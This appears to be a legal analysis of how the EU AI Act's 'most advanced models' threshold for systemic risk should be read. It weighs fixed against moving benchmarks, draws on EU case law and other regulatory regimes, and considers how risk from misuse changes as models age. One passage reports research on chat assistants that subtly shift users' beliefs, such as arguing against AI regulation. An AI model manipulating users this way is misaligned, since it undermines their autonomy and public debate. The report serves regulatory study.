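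Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, is a real example. It was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, but scores about 17 points lower than the small GPT-5.4 nano on Epoch AI's index. Meta could easily argue against classification if the standard rises as newer models improve. Otherwise, it must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks three years after the weights became available for anyone to download.

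By August 2027, even the strongest models from before the cut-off will be at least two years old. If progress continues at its recent pace, under a fully dynamic reading every unmodified model from that period could lose the classification before its provider had to comply with the systemic-risk obligations.

The guidelines apply the transitional rule to a model's entire lifecycle, and the FAQ confirms that the rule may cover a "release" happening now. Suppose a provider put a model on the market in June 2025 and launches a much improved version, built on the same pre-training run, in December 2026. The provider may have until August 2027 to comply, even if the new version is close to the frontier when it launches.

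### Exit rules for platforms and banks

Other laws that single out the largest or most important companies are more explicit about how a company leaves the category. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated three more services on 31 August 2026. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) lists their average monthly EU users as about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. There are now 28 designated services, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the three new ones have until January 2027 to comply.

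Under Article 33 of the DSA, the Commission must end a designation once a service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. To lose its designation, Roblox would have to lose about 1.6 million users and not win them back during that year, regardless of how many users Reddit has. Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the AI Act, under which a model could lose its classification even if its customers and everything else about it stayed the same.

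A one-year waiting period would be less useful for AI models than for services whose classification depends on user numbers. User numbers go up and down, so the wait prevents a service from losing its classification over a dip of a few months. The capability frontier hardly ever falls back, so the wait would usually only delay a model's exit. If the AI Act had such a rule, Model A, overtaken in October 2024, would lose its classification in October 2025.

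The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission must review at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the conditions. It can also reopen a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the information behind it was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The AI Act guidelines use almost the same wording for reopening accepted rebuttals. However, reopening a DMA designation can release a company from its duties, while reopening a rebuttal can only bring a model back into the classification. Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 business users matches one of the DMA's thresholds, but the DMA counts businesses that were active during the year, so a platform can fall below the threshold if it loses business users.

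The closest parallel to a fully dynamic reading is the list of globally important banks that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes every November. Banks on the list must hold extra capital. A bank's score is roughly its share of the activity of the world's largest banks, averaged across measures such as size, complexity and cross-border business. A score of 1.3% or more normally puts a bank on the list. If a bank with a score of 1.4% keeps its business unchanged while the total grows by 10%, its score falls to 1.27%, below the threshold.

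| Rule | What status depends on | When the authority checks | Can a rival's growth end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | The service's own users, against a set number | Exit after an uninterrupted year below 45 million | No |
| DMA | The company's own size and market position | At least every three years, or sooner if facts change | Only by weakening that position |
| Globally important banks | The bank's share of a total | Every year | Yes |
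| AI Act, designated under Annex XIII | The Annex XIII criteria | On request, from six months after designation | Perhaps |
| AI Act, entered through compute | Presumed capabilities, compared with those of the most advanced models | No set time | Depends on the reading |

The banking rules show that a regulator can run a relative test on a regular schedule. They also give banks notice, since a change in the capital requirement takes effect more than a year after the list appears. The AI Act has a relative test but no schedule, which makes it less likely that the legislators intended continual re-measurement. This argument is only moderately strong, because the legislators added the upper tier late in the negotiations and may have overlooked the question.

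### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. Sixteen months later, it appears to have published no list of systemic-risk models, and no designation or accepted rebuttal has become public. Providers may have submitted rebuttals that outsiders don't know about, since Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to announce its decisions on them.

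The AI Office has started to use its other powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

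Those topics largely match the duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of systemic-risk models. The AI Office therefore seems to have a working idea of which models are in the class, probably based on the notifications it has received. Without a published list, outsiders can't check whether the Office counts any model from 2024.

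## Legal certainty for providers

There is no official list where a company can check whether its 2024 model is still in the systemic-risk class. If the model was classified because of its compute, the company also has no set procedure for asking. Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires rules to make people's obligations clear. In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues invoke this principle against the dynamic reading, but their own reading must satisfy it too.

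### What the principle requires

In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), the Court of Justice held that rules should be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. Belgium had challenged a Commission regulation on employment subsidies, partly because it found the wording unclear. One definition covered anyone who was under 25 or had finished full-time education within the past two years, and who had never had a regular job. Belgium could not tell whether the last condition applied to everyone under 25.

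The Court answered by looking at the definition's purpose, which was to help people without work experience into a first job. It accepted that some uncertainty can be inherent in a rule. Because Belgium's complaints rested on hypothetical situations, the Court asked only whether the ambiguity made it difficult to resolve doubts "with sufficient certainty".

The standard is stricter for rules that cost people money, as the Court explained in *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009). Plantanol sold a diesel substitute made largely of rapeseed oil, and German law had promised a tax exemption for such fuels until the end of 2009. A law of 18 December 2006 withdrew the exemption from 1 January 2007. Plantanol said that the local customs office did not know about the change when the company contacted it that January, and that the new tax forms arrived only in mid-March.

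Even so, the Court held that legal certainty did not in principle prevent the withdrawal. Since 2004, German law had required the authorities to keep reviewing the exemption as raw material prices changed, so a "prudent and circumspect" business should have foreseen that the exemption might not last. The Court left the final assessment to the German court, which also had to consider the short notice, the poor publicity and the fact that the legislature had confirmed the 2009 date only five months before the withdrawal.

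Businesses can't count on the law staying the same. Under *Vereniging voor Energie, Milieu en Water and Others* (2005), a case about access to Dutch power lines, they can challenge only the way a legislature introduces a change. The legislature must take account of their situation and, where appropriate, adapt how the new rules apply to them. A provider therefore has no valid complaint merely because the capability threshold changes, but it may have one if the change comes without warning.

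The closest case to the AI Act concerns the Digital Services Act. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how the online fashion shop Zalando contested its designation as a very large platform. Zalando had 83 million monthly visitors, above the threshold of 45 million, but attributed only about 31 million of them to goods from outside sellers, the part of its business that the law covers. It argued that the law did not explain how to count users, and that the Commission could have done so in a delegated act but had not.

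The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It held that legal certainty does not require rules to remove all doubt, that the missing delegated act did not breach the principle, and that Zalando was responsible for choosing a reliable way to count. The company told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and said the lack of a common method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

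If that judgment stands, a provider is unlikely to defeat Article 3(64) of the AI Act just by pointing out that the Commission has not specified benchmarks. However, the Digital Services Act is more precise because it sets a number and leaves open only how to count. Article 3(64) sets no number and also leaves open which models to compare.

### Fines

Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits convicting anyone of a criminal offence for an act that was not an offence at the time. The EU courts have applied the same requirement to the Commission's competition fines, which are administrative, like fines under the AI Act. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy that had helped to run two cartels argued that it could not have foreseen a fine because it did not sell the products concerned. The Court of Justice upheld the fines. It held that judges may clarify an offence case by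 case if the result was reasonably foreseeable, and it expects professional businesses to take legal advice.

The courts would probably apply the requirement of legal certainty to AI Act fines, since these can reach 3% of worldwide turnover and are meant to deter. The requirement is easy to meet for a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, because the provider knows that it must comply with the systemic-risk obligations unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal.

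A fine for a model below that threshold would be much harder to justify. If the Commission penalised a provider for failing to notice that its model matched "the most advanced" ones, the provider could reply that no official source gives a date, a list or a score for identifying those models, and that the Commission had said it did not expect such providers to comply. A court would probably overturn the fine on either the static or the dynamic reading.

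### When rivals release better models

Hacker and colleagues' main complaint about certainty is that the dynamic reading makes a provider's duties depend on its competitors. GPT-4o, for example, could lose its systemic-risk classification within months, and providers that had built compliance programmes around it could not plan for the long term.

One fair objection to continual re-measurement is that a provider's obligations can lapse and return within months. Suppose a company's only model scores 86 in December 2026, just above a threshold of 85. Rivals' progress raises the threshold to 92 in the spring, so the company disbands the team that tests the model and reports incidents. In the summer, the company improves the model's score to 94 and needs the team again.

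Under the dynamic reading, a competitor's release can only take an existing model out of the systemic-risk class, because better models raise the capability level required for classification. No provider therefore acquires new duties for an unchanged model. Legal certainty mainly protects people from unexpected burdens, and a provider that unexpectedly loses some duties can carry on as before.

The largest companies would also notice little difference. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may be able to develop some of its measures once and apply them to all its models with systemic risk. A company that regularly releases frontier models will always have at least one such model, so it needs a compliance programme anyway. Disruption would mainly affect companies with one or two models near the threshold.

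On the notification-date reading, competitors' releases no longer affect a model's classification once its provider has notified the Commission, but they can still affect it while the provider is planning the model. Model B's provider notified in January 2026 with a forecast of 70, when the bar was 68. If a rival had released a strong model in December 2025 and pushed the bar to 72, the provider would have had an argument for keeping B out of the systemic-risk category.

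Hacker and colleagues' alternative is a stable class with duties that adapt through the code of practice. Under it, a provider would know that it had extra duties, but not what they would be in two years.

Changes to the code are at least easier to anticipate than a competitor's launch, because providers help draft it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, considers this a weakness because the companies that create the risks help define their own obligations. The code is also voluntary, so a provider that has not signed it must show compliance another way. More importantly, the code can adapt the duties just as well if the standard for classification changes, so although it makes a fixed class more workable, this advantage is not unique to the static reading.

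### What a fixed bar would need

If the threshold were fixed in August 2024, a provider could measure its model once and rely on the result. But it would need to know the comparison date, which models were the most advanced on that date, and how to measure them. No official source settles any of this. The Joint Research Centre proposal offers a measurement method, but no official threshold.

The date on which the bar is fixed can make a large difference. A bar set by Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, when the rules on models began to apply, would be roughly 16 points higher on Epoch AI's index than one set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.5 Flash fall between the two, so only the earlier date would put them in the systemic-risk class. Hacker and colleagues choose August 2024, but a provider can't be sure that a court would agree. Even if it did, someone would have to decide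 how far down the 2024 rankings "most advanced" extends.

Under a static reading, the Commission would have to identify the reference models and their scores only once, whereas a moving bar would require it to do so repeatedly. A single page listing them would remove most of the doubt. Few providers would need to consult it, because nearly every recent model is well above any plausible bar for August 2024.

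Many of those providers don't expect to be in the systemic-risk class, because their models were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If a court adopted the fixed bar, companies with small, cheap models would learn that they had already been in the class.

The nearly fixed bar loses part of the static reading's advantage, because providers can't predict its "slight increases". A company that expects its next model to score 61 can't tell whether the bar will be 58 or 62. A larger increase on a published schedule would be easier to plan for.

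### How predictable a moving bar can be

Supporters of a changing threshold can reply that a rule may change and still be predictable. Predictability would require a published threshold, advance notice of changes, and a single measurement when the provider notifies the Commission.

The compute threshold already meets the first two conditions. The Act sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can change it only by a delegated act, which normally takes months to come into force. Providers also have notice from the Act that the number may change, much as Plantanol had notice from the review clause in German law.

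The capability threshold for classifying a model as posing systemic risk does not give providers legal certainty. The Commission's guidelines say that providers should expect the threshold to change, but do not specify its current level. A provider can find out the current level only by filing a rebuttal, and the Commission does not have to publish its decisions on rebuttals.

The Commission could fix this by publishing a reference model and a score every January and July, to apply six months later. Longer notice makes the rule easier to plan around, but it also brings in more models that are no longer among the best. In the running example, the bar rises from 68 in January 2026 to 85 in December, or about 1.5 points a month. A bar of 68 published in January would apply from July to December, so it would be about 9 points too low in July and 17 points too low in December. If model B were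 notified in December with a score of 70, it would be in the class because it was 2 points above the published bar, even though it was 15 points below the current one.

Early notification creates a further difficulty because the provider may have to compare a forecast, based for example on smaller models' results, with a group of models that keeps changing while it prepares its case. If B's forecast of 70 could be wrong by 5 points either way, its provider can't tell whether B will end up above a bar of 68. The law firm DLA Piper adds that it can be hard to show that a model will not develop unexpected abilities. Carey argues that nobody can really determine a model's capabilities until developers have worked with it or it is on the market, so any earlier assessment is only an approximation.

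However, this uncertainty affects only the provider's chance of getting its model out of the systemic-risk class. If the provider can't make a convincing forecast, the model stays in the class, and the provider can plan on that basis from the first day of training.

The readings therefore expose providers to different kinds of uncertainty:

| | Bar fixed in August 2024 | Nearly fixed bar | Notification-date reading | Continual re-measurement |
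|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the comparison | August 2024 | August 2024, with later adjustments | Day of notification | Any day |
| How often someone must measure the leading models | Once | Once, and again for each increase | Whenever a provider contests its classification | Constantly |
| Can a rival's release change the status of an existing model? | No | No, if increases don't apply to existing models | No | Yes |
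| Can it change the outcome for a planned model? | No | Rarely | Yes, until notification | Yes |

The fixed bar would give providers the most legal certainty if the Commission published it. The notification-date reading would come a fairly close second, and continual re-measurement would clearly come last. The fixed bar's advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because the Commission has rejected that reading and is unlikely to publish a list for it.

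### Rules that are built to change

Carey doubts that rules of this kind can give providers much certainty. He argues that the legislators turned the uncertainty about what advanced models might do into a legal category without reducing it. In his view, the definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it refers to whatever the best models can do. The thresholds are based on the performance of past models, and any revisions will be too. A provider can therefore predict the procedure for changing the rules, but not what the new rules will require.

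He compares this with EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. The rules adopted a scientific view that did not last. Scientists later questioned it because removing the largest fish leaves a stock that is less likely to produce large fish.

Carey also draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to describe a dilemma for regulators. Detailed rules are predictable for companies but adapt badly to surprises, while open rules adapt well but are hard to anticipate. The static reading is more prone to the first problem and the dynamic reading to the second. Carey's criticism applies to both readings, since he objects to thresholds that keep changing and to those anchored in the past.

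Carey's article is more persuasive about the quality of the rules than about their validity. The Court's decision in *Plantanol* suggests that a business can sometimes have fair warning even if it knows only that the authorities will review a rule. Carey also expected the Commission to adjust the compute threshold often because training runs were growing so fast, but it has not done so once. So far, providers have faced a fixed threshold whose relation to the frontier changes.

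Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* is more optimistic about flexible rules. It covers a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, which rely partly on a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission can add uses to this list, but only within eight fixed areas. Cabral would have preferred a test in which providers assess the risk of their own systems, with the current list serving as a presumption.

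Cabral argues that a closed list can give companies less certainty than a test, even though it looks more certain. New technology is more likely to force legislators to amend a list, and companies can't predict what the amendment will contain. He points to general-purpose models, for which legislators created a new category after ChatGPT appeared. A company with a long development cycle is better off with a test it can apply today to learn how the law will probably treat a product it plans to release in a few years.

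This argument does not apply straightforwardly to "most advanced". Cabral's test depends on the provider's own system, so its result should not change unless the system does. A test against a moving frontier depends on other companies' products, so today's result is a poor guide to how a model released in two years would be classified. His reasoning here favours a fixed capability level, but his warning about amendments favours a moving one, because a threshold left at its 2024 level would cover more and more ordinary models until legislators came under pressure to change it.

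Cabral also accepts that replacing the list now would itself create uncertainty, and he would wait for one of the Act's scheduled reviews, the first due by August 2028. The same caution applies to putting a date into Article 3(64), though that amendment would be much smaller.

### How far providers can rely on the guidelines

For now, the Commission's 2025 guidelines are the best evidence of how it will apply the definition, but they are not binding. In *Belgium v Commission*, the Court of Justice confirmed that a binding regulation takes precedence over Commission guidelines if the two conflict. If the Court found that the legislators meant the definition to refer to the models of August 2024, the guidelines could not override that reading.

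The Commission's guidelines would still offer providers some protection against fines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and can't depart from them in an individual case without good reason. A provider that followed the guidelines could therefore argue that the Commission may not fine it for doing so.

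EU courts generally protect only expectations that rest on precise assurances, and the Commission gives few about the capability threshold. It says that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary", and it can revise its guidelines.

A ruling from the Court could also apply retroactively, because the Court's interpretation of a provision normally applies from the day the provision took effect. If the Court adopted the fixed bar, a small model released in March 2026 would turn out to have been in the systemic-risk class since its release, and its provider would have missed every risk assessment since then. If it adopted continual re-measurement, some providers would learn that they had spent years complying with duties that had already lapsed.

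Providers that challenge a designation may wait a long time for a judgment. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and the General Court ruled in September 2025, according to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). That is a little over 28 months. At the same pace, a provider that challenged a decision made in December 2026 would get its first judgment in about April 2029, and either side could then appeal.

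## Whether the classification follows the risk

A clear rule can still put the heaviest duties on the wrong models. Hacker and Holweg prefer a fixed threshold mainly because they think it keeps duties in line with risk, as the AI Act's risk-based approach requires.

*Recital 26*, in the European Commission's official text of the AI Act, states that the type and content of the rules should fit the "intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can create. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes this approach as stricter rules for higher risk, so a spam filter has few duties or none.

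Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two, but people usually multiply them. A one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing €1 trillion then counts the same as a certain loss of €2 for each of 50 million people, since both come to €100 million.

Recital 26 supports the static reading less than it seems to, because it covers AI systems and mentions only bans, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties, not general-purpose models. The principle behind it is broader, though. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers connects the recital with proportionality, the principle that EU laws should go no further than their aims require, and describes the goal as a balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and fundamental rights. Duties can upset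 that balance if they are too light for a dangerous old model or too heavy for a harmless new one.

Carey argues that the rules on models abandon proportionality, because a model either presents systemic risk or doesn't. If the threshold is a score of 85, the provider of a model that scores 86 can face all four duties in Article 55, while the provider of a model that scores 84 faces none of them, though the two models are about equally dangerous. The static and dynamic readings both keep this jump but put it in different places.

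### An unchanged model in a changing world

In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues argue that GPT-4o would remain just as risky after the release of a better model, because it would have the same users, the same role in critical systems and the same potential for harm.

This is true on the day of release but less so two years later, because systemic risk depends on more than capability. The factors in *Recital 110* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include the model's reach, its reliability and security, the conditions of misuse, and its access to tools.

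A model's reach usually falls as it ages. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still build on it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own developer service in October 2025.

Better tools can raise the risk again. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, free programs for automated penetration testing, such as Artex and Cairn, appeared in 2026. Someone may be able to connect a 2024 model to one of these programs, which didn't exist when the provider tested the model.

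An unchanged model can therefore become more or less dangerous, and a rival model's benchmark score is a poor guide to which has happened. This is a good reason not to release Model A from its duties just because the bar has moved to 85, but A's own score from 2024 is also a weak reason to keep those duties in place indefinitely.

The draft also argues that a new release can make older models less safe. Staff move to the new model, so they monitor the old one less closely and leave its security holes open. Attackers have had more time to learn the old model's weaknesses, and companies may have built it into systems that are hard to update.

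There is little direct evidence that model providers lose interest in their older products. Hacker and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2024) on banks, where old AI and divided responsibility for systems lead to recurring failures, but that example is about how banks maintain their systems.

A model's weights don't wear out, so neglect can raise the risk only through the safeguards around them, such as filters, monitoring and access controls. The provider of a closed model runs these safeguards itself and can end the risk by switching the model off, so neglect matters mostly between the successor's release and the old model's retirement. For GPT-4o in ChatGPT, that period began with the release of GPT-5 and lasted about six months. Continual re-measurement could still do damage during such a period, because it could let a provider stop tracking serious incidents while millions of people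 were using the model.

Open models have no retirement date, and Meta can't make people who downloaded Llama 3.1-405B install a safer version. The European Commission also says in its questions and answers that safeguards are easier to bypass or remove on open models. Neglect is therefore most dangerous with open models, but a continuing duty on the provider also achieves least with them. Meta could keep testing the model and publishing warnings, but it had far more influence before the release. This is a reason to measure models early, which both the fixed bar and the notification-date reading allow.

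### What an older model adds

The Commission focuses on the frontier mainly because the most advanced models may pose new risks. The first model that can plan a complex cyberattack presents a problem that nobody has dealt with, but by the tenth such model the problem is mostly familiar. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't favour a moving threshold over a fixed one. A model more capable than any from 2026 is also more capable than any from 2024, so it would exceed either threshold.

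The case for a moving threshold depends on whether regulators can safely exclude the models below it. They can if those models add little risk when stronger models already exist.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with ordinary tools. Help from Model A raises this to 5%, and help from a newer model raises it to 9%.

| What the attacker can use | Chance of success | Chance if A did not exist | Risk that A adds |
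|---|---|---|---|
| Only Model A | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Model A and a stronger open model | 9% | 9% | None |
| Model A and a stronger model that refuses to help | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

A's absolute risk is the same in all three rows, since an attacker who uses it succeeds 5% of the time. Its added risk disappears once a stronger model is freely available. Article 3(2) doesn't mention what would have happened without the model, so its wording fits absolute risk slightly better. But added risk is a better guide to what duties can achieve. In the second row, perfect safeguards on A wouldn't protect the hospital, because the attacker would use the other model.

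Calculating added risk one model at a time is misleading. If five open models each give the attacker a 9% chance, removing any one of them leaves that chance unchanged, so each appears to add no risk even though together they raise the chance from 2% to 9%. A regulator would have to consider all the models at that level as a group.

Better defences reduce the risk no matter what other companies have released. If the hospital fixes the weaknesses that A can find, A becomes less useful to attackers. That lowers the probability of harm, so it counts under Article 3(2) on either view.

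The Commission expects some adaptation of this kind, but defenders don't always keep up. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI now lets attackers exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. An older model may still find those weaknesses if they haven't been fixed.

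### Guarded models and open ones

The argument about added risk also assumes that attackers can use the stronger model, and often they can. A note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, describes Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. A provider's safeguards therefore don't block every attacker.

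But Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and according to the note, more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. ITPro reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models. The NCSC had already assessed in 2025 that most threat groups without advanced AI programmes of their own would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

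A guarded model therefore only partly replaces an open one. This hardly matters for a model from 2024, because newer open models have replaced it too. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released in late January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models that were only about two months old, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who wants an open model has little reason to choose Llama 3.1-405B, which is weaker than many newer models and expensive to run.

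The moving bar works less well for the newest open models. Suppose the best closed model scores 92 in December 2026 and the frontier has been rising by 1.5 points a month. An open model four months behind scores 86 and clears the bar of 85, while one six months behind scores 83 and doesn't. If the second model is the best open model available, it may add more risk of misuse than any guarded model above the bar. A regulator that sets the bar based on closed models' scores could leave it out of the classification.

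### Small models under an old bar

A bar fixed in August 2024 has the opposite problem, because by December 2026 it covers nearly every recent model, including some that run on a home computer. A small company that publishes the weights of such a model would have the four duties in Article 55, including protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity even though anyone can already download it.

Supporters of the fixed bar can reply that cheap models deserve this attention. If a model with 60 points was dangerous in 2024, a free one with the same score may be worse, because more people can run it. The 2025 draft similarly argues that less advanced models are easier for malicious people to use because they need less computing power.

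This reply depends on whether the leading models of 2024 were dangerous. Legislators had little experience with such models when they wrote the definition, so the classification was partly a precaution. Regulators have since had more than two years to observe models at that level. If they find serious harm, the cheap models that match them belong in the class. If they don't, the precaution becomes harder to justify, and one more small model adds almost no risk when hundreds of similar ones are available.

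The code of practice could reduce the burden. The Commission notes in its questions and answers that the code's performance indicators should reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. But a small provider would still have all four duties, and the AI Office would have to divide its attention among far more models. This is probably the best argument for a moving standard, and it gets stronger every year.

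### Three meanings of "specific to"

A model that meets the capability requirement may still not belong in the systemic-risk class. In their revised paper, Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, which means a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. They distinguish three meanings of "specific to", and the choice between them matters a lot for older models.

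Under the first meaning, a category of risk, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism, would count only if the most advanced models alone created it. Weaker models can contribute to all of these, so almost no category would count. A's provider could then say that its model presents no systemic risk, and so could the provider of the most advanced model.

The second concerns the level of risk. A risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. For example, if an older model gave a would-be terrorist a little help with a biological weapon and a newer one gave much more, the difference would make the risk systemic.

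Hacker and colleagues think this meaning prevails because it fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2) and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risk increases with capabilities. It also fits the code of practice, under which participating providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Weaker models can also contribute to some of these, so the drafters can't have meant only risks that are unique to frontier models.

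Under the third meaning, a risk counts if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one that weaker models share, such as writing fluent text. Hacker and colleagues reject this reading because Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if nearly every language model had those capabilities.

| Meaning of "specific to" | Help with biological weapons | False information | Model A in December 2026 |
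|---|---|---|---|
| A category of risk that only the most advanced models create | Not specific | Not specific | Presents no systemic risk, but newer models hardly do either |
| A clearly higher level of risk than in weaker models | Specific | Doubtful | Depends on the date of the comparison |
| A risk from any capability that the most advanced models have | Specific | Specific | Can still present systemic risk, like most language models |

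The second meaning again depends on the missing date, because a level of risk can be higher only in comparison with some weaker model. If the comparison stays fixed at August 2024, A will always give an attacker noticeably more help than the models of 2023 could. If it moves to December 2026, A becomes one of the weaker models that the newest ones have to exceed.

This test can exclude risks that cause actual harm, such as false information. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found hallucination rates (the share of made-up answers) of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Because the older model is worse, the risk isn't specific to the more advanced one and may not count as systemic for either. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow counterargument, that errors in newer models do more damage because they sound more convincing.

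The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, while hidden bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how widely models are used at least as much as on how capable they are.

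### Harm from models below the frontier

Large-scale harm doesn't require a frontier model. Hacker and colleagues point to "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. They also mention Grok, which produced such images at scale on the social network X. Grok is weaker evidence because its developer, xAI, is a leading AI company, and X did much to spread the images.

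The EU responded to this abuse in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, by prohibiting providers from marketing AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. It applies whether the underlying model is old or new, and doesn't require comparing that model with the most advanced ones.

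This supports the dynamic reading, since it shows that a model outside the systemic-risk class can still fall under strict rules. However, the legislators acted only after these applications had become widespread, whereas Article 55 requires providers to look for systemic risks before the harm happens.

In November 2026, the NCSC warned of a significant rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined automated tools with cheap, efficient open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers found no new kinds of weakness, but the tools let them work faster, more persistently and at low cost. UA.News reports that such tools often search the internet for exposed systems and try lists of weak passwords, and that some attacks led to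 break-ins and disrupted organisations' work.

These reports don't name the models or give the share of attacks that used open ones. Cheap open models from autumn 2026 are probably well above any plausible threshold for August 2024, and many are probably below a threshold near the current frontier. A fixed threshold would therefore include more of them than one that moves with the frontier.

Including them in the class might not have prevented the attacks. A program that tries weak passwords doesn't need high-impact capabilities, so under the second meaning of "specific to" the risk might not count as systemic. Requiring the provider to assess misuse before release could help, but attackers can remove safeguards from downloaded weights. The illegal resellers are a different problem, because they may be selling access to closed models that are already in the class.

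Other harms come from ordinary use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes chat assistants that gradually influence what their users know and believe. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. The effect on each user is tiny, but the combined effect can matter when millions use the same model.

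Röttger and colleagues say that this can happen with any reasonably capable language model, not only frontier models. They expect the harm to be less severe than the worst dangers from frontier models, but consider it almost certain that it is already happening. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a mild harm that is almost certain could be as great a risk as an unlikely disaster. Comparing benchmark scores would not detect it under either reading.

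### What designation can catch

A dynamic reading doesn't have to exclude all these models, because the Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. Under recital 111 (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk), a model can be classified as posing systemic risk either for its high-impact capabilities or because its reach gives it a significant effect on the EU market.

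Designation works best for an old model that is still popular. If A fell below the bar but 20 million Europeans used it every month, the Commission could designate it because of those users. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users to the authority, which would make such cases easier to find. Designation could address much of Hacker and colleagues' complaint about models like GPT-4o if the Commission acted before the old duties lapsed.

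Counting users works less well for open models that criminals use. Attackers don't register as business customers, and the provider's user count doesn't include people who run downloaded weights on their own computers. The Commission could rely on other criteria, such as the model's autonomy and its access to tools. But it would still have to show an equivalent impact, and the provider could reply that simple attacks aren't specific to high-impact capabilities.

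User numbers can also miss a model that is used in only a few important places. If three electricity networks relied on an old model, for example, it might have only three business customers. Carey gives the example of a model below the compute threshold that a company builds into critical infrastructure. Röttger and colleagues leave such cases out of their study, and Annex XIII has no criterion for where people use a model.

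Nudification tools are even harder to reach through designation, because some image models are too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission does accept that a model limited to images can qualify if it is flexible enough. The new ban suits these tools much better than designation does.

### Separating the risk from the list of models

Hacker and colleagues propose an amendment under which systemic risk would cover serious harm that can spread through products built on a model, regardless of how the model compares with others. A separate provision would list the models whose providers have the duties in Article 55.

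The criteria for that list could include training compute, provider size, a benchmark score, or a release date. Leaving a model off the list wouldn't imply that it is safe. Legislators might choose such criteria to spare small companies, to draw a clear line, or to direct a limited number of officials to the most likely sources of harm.

Under this arrangement, the law could acknowledge that A presents systemic risk and still exempt its provider. People could debate whether the exemption was wise without treating A as harmless because a rival had released a better model. The dispute over "specific to" would also matter much less. If legislators changed the designation rule to match, the Commission could act on the harm from a weaker model without first comparing that model to the frontier.

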